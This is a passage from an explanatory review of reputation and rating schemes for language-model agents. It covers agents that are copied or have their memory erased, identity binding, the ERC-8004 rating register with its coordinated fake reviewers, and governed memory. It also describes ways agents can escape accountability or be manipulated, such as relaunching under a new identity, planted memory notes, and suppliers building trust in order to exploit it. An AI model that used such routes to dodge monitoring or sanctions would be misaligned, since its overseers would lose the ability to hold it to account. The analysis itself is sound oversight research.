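| Each copy starts with no record | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| Both copies add to one shared record | 0.70 | 0.70 |

An honest supplier can't tell from any of these scores how the southern copy would treat it. The copy will probably pay an honest newcomer promptly if its notes name the suppliers that shipped short, but it may make the newcomer wait for payment if it has condensed those notes into a warning about suppliers in general.

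Inheritance can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. If a market gives 100 copies the original's record and then adds up all the records for that model, 40 good outcomes become 4,000 and the score rises to 0.9998. The beta formula requires independent outcomes, but only 40 of the 4,000 are independent.

The erased copy is harder to judge because the effect of erasing the notes depends on what they contributed. The agent that answered questions about health records did far better with saved, verified answers than without them, so erasing good records can make an agent much worse. Erasing bad records can help, since GPT-OSS-20B cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma with no history than with 80 rounds of it.

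### The case against rating agents

In *Dissociative Identity*, Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue that language-model agents can't carry a reputation. A reputation helps others predict how the rated party will behave and gives that party a reason to behave well. The paper lists eight conditions for this to work. The rated party must persist, behave consistently and deal with others repeatedly. Both it and the community must remember what happened, and others must be able to observe its conduct. A bad reputation must harm it, a new identity must be hard to get, and others must learn from seeing it punished.

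Hu and colleagues begin their case against treating ratings as predictions by distinguishing an agent's container (its name, account or web address) from its configuration (the model, instructions, tools and memory that determine what it does). Ratings attach to the container, but an operator can change the configuration without telling anyone. A rating tied to the whole configuration would avoid this problem, but it would expire whenever the agent added a note to its memory. Hu and colleagues doubt that any identity scheme could realistically keep up with every such change.

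They also argue that a bad rating can't discipline an agent, because the agent's weights stay fixed while it works and its memory sits in a database that the operator can wipe. In a thought experiment they call a "virtual jail", somebody adds text to an agent's input saying that it has been punished for misconduct. The agent may express regret and promise to reform, but it loses the lesson once someone clears the text. Shutting the agent down achieves little either, because the operator can start an identical one within seconds.

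Hu and colleagues conclude that governance should rely on observation and on rules set in advance. Software would tie an agent's identity to its configuration, compare its actions with a declared specification, and restrict or stop the agent when the two differ. Such a rule might block the purchasing agent from making any payment above a fixed limit, whatever its score.

### Firms, operators and versions

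Firms are a counterexample, because their staff and managers change and they still have reputations that customers find useful. Hu and colleagues reply that a firm's reputation ultimately rests on people who suffer when it behaves badly, since shareholders lose money, executives may face prosecution and employees can lose their jobs. But this argument also supports rating operators, because the company that runs an agent has shareholders and executives too.

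Hu and colleagues accept that operators can bear the consequences when it is clear who they are, as it is with most of today's services. They expect this to become harder as agents delegate work to other agents, because the person who takes the blame may have had little knowledge or control of what happened. Some agents may have no owner. They discuss a proposal for an "algorithmic corporation", a legal entity that people own and AI systems run. It could hold property and be sued. They see it as a way to guarantee a responsible owner, not to make the agent itself accountable.

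Existing markets can do more than lower a rating to hold operators to account. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, point out that a platform can also exclude a participant, keep its transaction history and require verified payment details. An operator that can cheaply relaunch a badly rated agent under a new identity has much less to lose from misconduct. The market can also require a deposit that the operator forfeits after misconduct, although Gatta and colleagues note that this makes honest business more expensive.

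Tying records to versions would address the complaint about silent changes, because a rating earned by version 12 would not automatically count for version 13. How well this works depends on how much an agent has to change before it counts as a new version.

### What the evidence on memory supports

Past treatment can keep affecting an agent that keeps notes, but only while the operator keeps the record, so the claim that consequences leave no lasting mark is too strong for such agents. The purchasing agent's note about a short delivery changes its payments for as long as the note stays in memory, and invented histories of cooperation made Liu and colleagues' models more cooperative. The operator's control over what the agent remembers is a good reason to direct sanctions at the operator.

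A rating can also help predict an agent's behaviour even if the agent doesn't respond to it. Crash-test ratings help people choose cars, though they don't change how the cars drive. But Hu and colleagues argue that updates, unstable behaviour and removable memory make predictions about agents unreliable. Their evidence shows that this can happen, but not how often. For drift, they cite Rath's paper, whose figures come from simulated workflows. They also cite *Agent Identity Evals* (Perrier and Bennett, 2025), which argues that an agent's continuity can suffer because language models keep no state of their own, respond partly at random and are sensitive to wording.

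The comparison with firms is also limited because an operator can change the model behind all its agents at once, while a firm rarely replaces all its staff overnight. Successive versions of a model sometimes reciprocated very differently in Affonso's games, so such a change could make all these agents' records out of date.

Rules set in advance apply regardless of what is in the agent's memory, so they are valuable where one failure would be very harmful. But while a payment limit protects the clinics, a supplier can't use it to predict whether it will be paid on time. Monitoring for sudden changes in behaviour could also raise false alarms. It would flag the southern copy when that copy first dealt with suppliers that ship short, even though its response rule hadn't changed. Rules can limit the damage an agent does, but a supplier choosing between agents that all obey them still needs some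 record of their conduct.

### Four things a rating could describe

A rating could describe the base model, the agent with a specified version of its memory, the operator, or the agent and one partner as a pair. Each kind of rating stays valid after some changes but not others.

| What the rating describes | What it survives | What makes it out of date |
|---|---|---|
| The base model | Copying and erasing an agent's memory | New weights |
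| The agent with a stated memory version | Copying, until the copies' memories diverge | A new model or new instructions, or a change in memory that alters its choices |
| The operator | Copying, erasure and routine updates | New owners, or new rules for supervising agents and managing their memory |
| The agent and one partner | Changes in how the agent treats others | A change in either side's conduct, or the loss of the agent's notes about that partner |

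A rating of the base model is the easiest to build up, because every agent that runs on the model adds evidence, but it is also the least specific. Hu and colleagues cite a 2025 index of AI agents in which most products used GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a rating of the model can't distinguish between the products that share it. It also doesn't cover what an agent has learned since it started work.

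A rating for a stated version of an agent's memory better predicts what the agent will do, but even an exact copy of the memory doesn't fully determine its next action. Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, distinguish information an agent has stored from active information, which can affect its next output. An instruction to protect privacy has no effect on a decision if the agent doesn't retrieve it from the database.

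Perrier and Bennett also show that an agent can pass a separate test of each instruction without ever having all of them active at the same time. Suppose the purchasing agent has three instructions: count the boxes, check the price and stay within budget. If each is in its input for 80% of decisions, independently of the others, all three are there for only 51% (0.8³). An auditor who asks about them one by one may still find that the agent knows them all. Perrier and Bennett therefore propose measuring both the share of periods in which each instruction appears at some point and the share in which all of them appear together at some moment, which can never be higher than the first.

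When the memory changes, the market could give the old record partial weight, such as a quarter. The purchasing agent's 40 good outcomes would then count as 10, and the new version would start at 11/12, or 0.92. After five late payments it would score 11/17, or 0.65, compared with 41/47, or 0.87, if the old record kept its full weight. The right discount depends on how much the change affects behaviour, which the operator could measure by testing copies with the old and new memories.

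A rating attached to the operator covers decisions that no single agent controls, such as whether people review the notes and when to start using a new model. It also applies to someone who can pay compensation. But one operator may run a careful purchasing agent and a careless sales agent, and a rating that averages the two would be inaccurate for both.

Rating the pair of agent and partner allows for reciprocity. There is also evidence that some failures occur only in particular pairings. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues ran more than 2,500 conversations between agents in 66 configurations and found that agents sometimes abandoned their assigned roles and mirrored their partners. They argue that an agent's performance on its own can't predict such failures. But a newcomer can learn little from a pair rating unless the record also shows how the partner behaved.

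All three copies of the purchasing agent can keep the ratings of their model and operator. The northern and southern copies can also start from the original's record, as long as nobody counts it twice, but each should build its own record from then on. The erased copy has lost the memory reflected in the 40 orders, so those orders should count for much less until it has a record of its own.

Separating records this way leaves less evidence for each rating. The Cairn system in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* instead gives each entity one canonical identity so that ratings from different observers can be combined. If each log entry lists the model, memory version, operator and partner, users can pool or separate the entries depending on the decision they need to make.

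### Proposals for binding identity to a running agent

A supplier can use version-specific ratings only if it can check which version it is dealing with. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, propose an identity with four layers:

- The algorithmic layer records the model's architecture and version, a snapshot of its configuration, and a hash of its weights. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file does.
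- The behavioural layer records measurements such as response time, refusal rate and benchmark scores.
- The cryptographic layer gives the agent an identifier and a private key, with which it can sign messages to prove who sent them.
- The delegation layer names the owner and sets out what the agent may do, and for how long.

Each layer can be checked against the others. If an agent is documented as responding in under 200 milliseconds but takes 220, somebody may have swapped the model, although an overloaded server could also explain the delay.

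Ramil and colleagues' list of attributes doesn't include memory. The configuration snapshot could include it in principle, but they describe that layer as static and rarely changing, which doesn't fit notes that the agent updates after every order. The behavioural layer might detect some effects of a changed memory, but response time would hardly reveal that an agent had started paying one supplier late.

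Ramil and colleagues also only partly address copying. They expect agents from the same release to share a model hash, and they use separate keys to tell the agents apart. But if the operator copies the private key too, the northern and southern copies can each sign as the other.

Other proposals also focus on the model and its owner. *The Agent Economy* suggests that agents use watermarks to prove which model they run or which data it was trained on, and that signed records of misbehaviour stay with them. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) says that existing work has not fully solved how to link user, code and responsibility in a way that others can verify.

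Under Hu and colleagues' proposal, any change to an agent's model, instructions, tools or memory would trigger a new evaluation and reset its reputation. They point to zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that would let an operator prove a configuration is unchanged without revealing it. Applied literally, the proposal would give an agent that writes a note after every order a new reputation each time. Its beta score could only be 1/2 before the order and 1/3 or 2/3 after it. Hu and colleagues say they haven't settled how fine-grained the link between reputation and configuration should be. One option would be to reset the rating when the agent's general rules change, but not when it files another delivery record.

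### What ratings attach to in practice

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering and rating AI agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single company controls. It went live in January 2026. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains up to 13 May 2026, about 173,000 registrations and 155,000 ratings.

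The ratings attach to a numbered token, which the owner can sell. The token points to a file that describes the agent and its services, and the owner can replace that file at any time. A version number is optional. If the purchasing agent were on this register, its operator could change the model, erase the memory or sell the token, and the ratings would stay with the token. A sale does clear the address that receives the agent's payments, so the standard accounts for a change of owner in payments.

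Many of the numbers don't correspond to a working agent. The table gives Xiong and colleagues' main results in percent. Ratings without evidence have neither proof of payment nor a link to a task.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrations with a valid file and a declared service | 3 | 4 | 15 |
| Ratings without evidence of a dealing | 98.7 | 100.0 | 99.3 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5 | 59.2 | 90.6 |
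| Rated agents left with no ratings once flagged ones are removed | 15.8 | 77.9 | 86.8 |

Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts got their first funds from the same source. This is indirect evidence of coordination, but in the largest groups the reviewers also gave many agents the same scores with the same labels. An operator can't rate its agent from its own account, but it can open another account and rate the agent from there. A rating typically cost between a quarter of a cent and six cents.

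Even honest ratings would be hard to combine, because the standard sets no common scale. The same field contains scores out of 5, scores out of 100, yes-or-no answers and revenue in dollars. Xiong and colleagues found no significant correlation between the same agents' scores on different blockchains.

The six recommendations include requiring evidence of a real interaction, fixing the rating scales, and limiting how much influence one person or company can have through many accounts. These changes would make ratings more accurate, but none of the six ties a rating to a version of the agent, so an accurate rating could still describe a model or memory that the operator has since replaced.

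### Governing what an agent remembers

Memory versions would be more informative if operators controlled how memory changes. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework called SSGM (Stability and Safety-Governed Memory), which puts a layer of software between the agent and its memory.

When the agent tries to save something, the software compares it with a set of protected facts and rejects it if the two contradict each other. When the agent looks something up, the software passes on only entries that come from a trusted source, that the current user may see and that are recent enough. The weight of an entry falls with the time Δτ since its last use:

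w = exp(−(Δτ/η)^κ),

where η sets how quickly entries age and κ sets the shape of the decline. The software ignores entries whose weight is below a threshold.

The framework also keeps both a working memory that the agent can rewrite and a separate log of the original events, which accepts only additions. The software periodically corrects the working memory against the log. If each update adds an error of at most ε, the total error can reach Tε after T updates, but a correction every N updates keeps it near Nε. With ε at 0.001, correcting the memory every 50 updates lowers the limit after 500 updates from 0.5 to 0.05 plus any error the corrections leave behind.

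This result assumes that corrections work well, and Lam and colleagues report no experiments. Their checks would miss some of the problems in earlier examples. The rule that a supplier is punctual only with Monday orders does not contradict any protected fact. A supplier that fills thirty small orders to gain the agent's trust leaves a log in which every entry is true. Strict checks can also cause errors. Lam and colleagues warn that the software might reject a user's new address because it conflicts with the old one. Checking every update also slows the agent down.

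Each rating could still refer to a point in the log, so that users know which memory it describes. If the operator finds a planted note and restores last month's memory, last month's ratings become relevant again. If the erased copy kept its log, a supplier could learn from it that the operator had wiped the working memory.

### Disclosure and privacy

To judge whether a rating still applies, a supplier would like to see what has changed in the purchasing agent's memory. But the agent's notes may include other suppliers' prices, details of disputes and information about patients. A dishonest supplier might also learn from them that the agent stops counting boxes after thirty full deliveries. Chishti and colleagues list this trade-off between privacy and verification among the open problems for reputation systems.

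Hu and colleagues say that monitoring agents differs from monitoring people, because agents have no relevant privacy interests and the monitoring would check whether they comply with a specification, not what people say in conversations. That distinction is hard to maintain when monitoring covers an agent's memory, because the memory often consists of what people have told the agent.

Partial disclosure helps somewhat. In Ramil and colleagues' scheme, an agent can show an auditor its identifier and owner without revealing its other attributes. An operator could similarly publish a hash of the memory, which would show that something had changed but not what. But the hash changes just as much when the agent corrects a spelling mistake as when it deletes every note about a dispute. An independent auditor could read both versions of the memory, test copies of the agent with each, and report only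 whether the agent now treats partners differently.

A log that accepts only additions makes the conflict harder to resolve. If the operator has to delete a patient's details, it must remove them from the log as well as from the working memory, and suppliers can then no longer be sure that it removed nothing else. The operator could keep personal details in a separate store and put only references to them in the log. Deleting the details would leave the logged sequence of events intact, although suppliers would still have to rely on someone's account of what was deleted.
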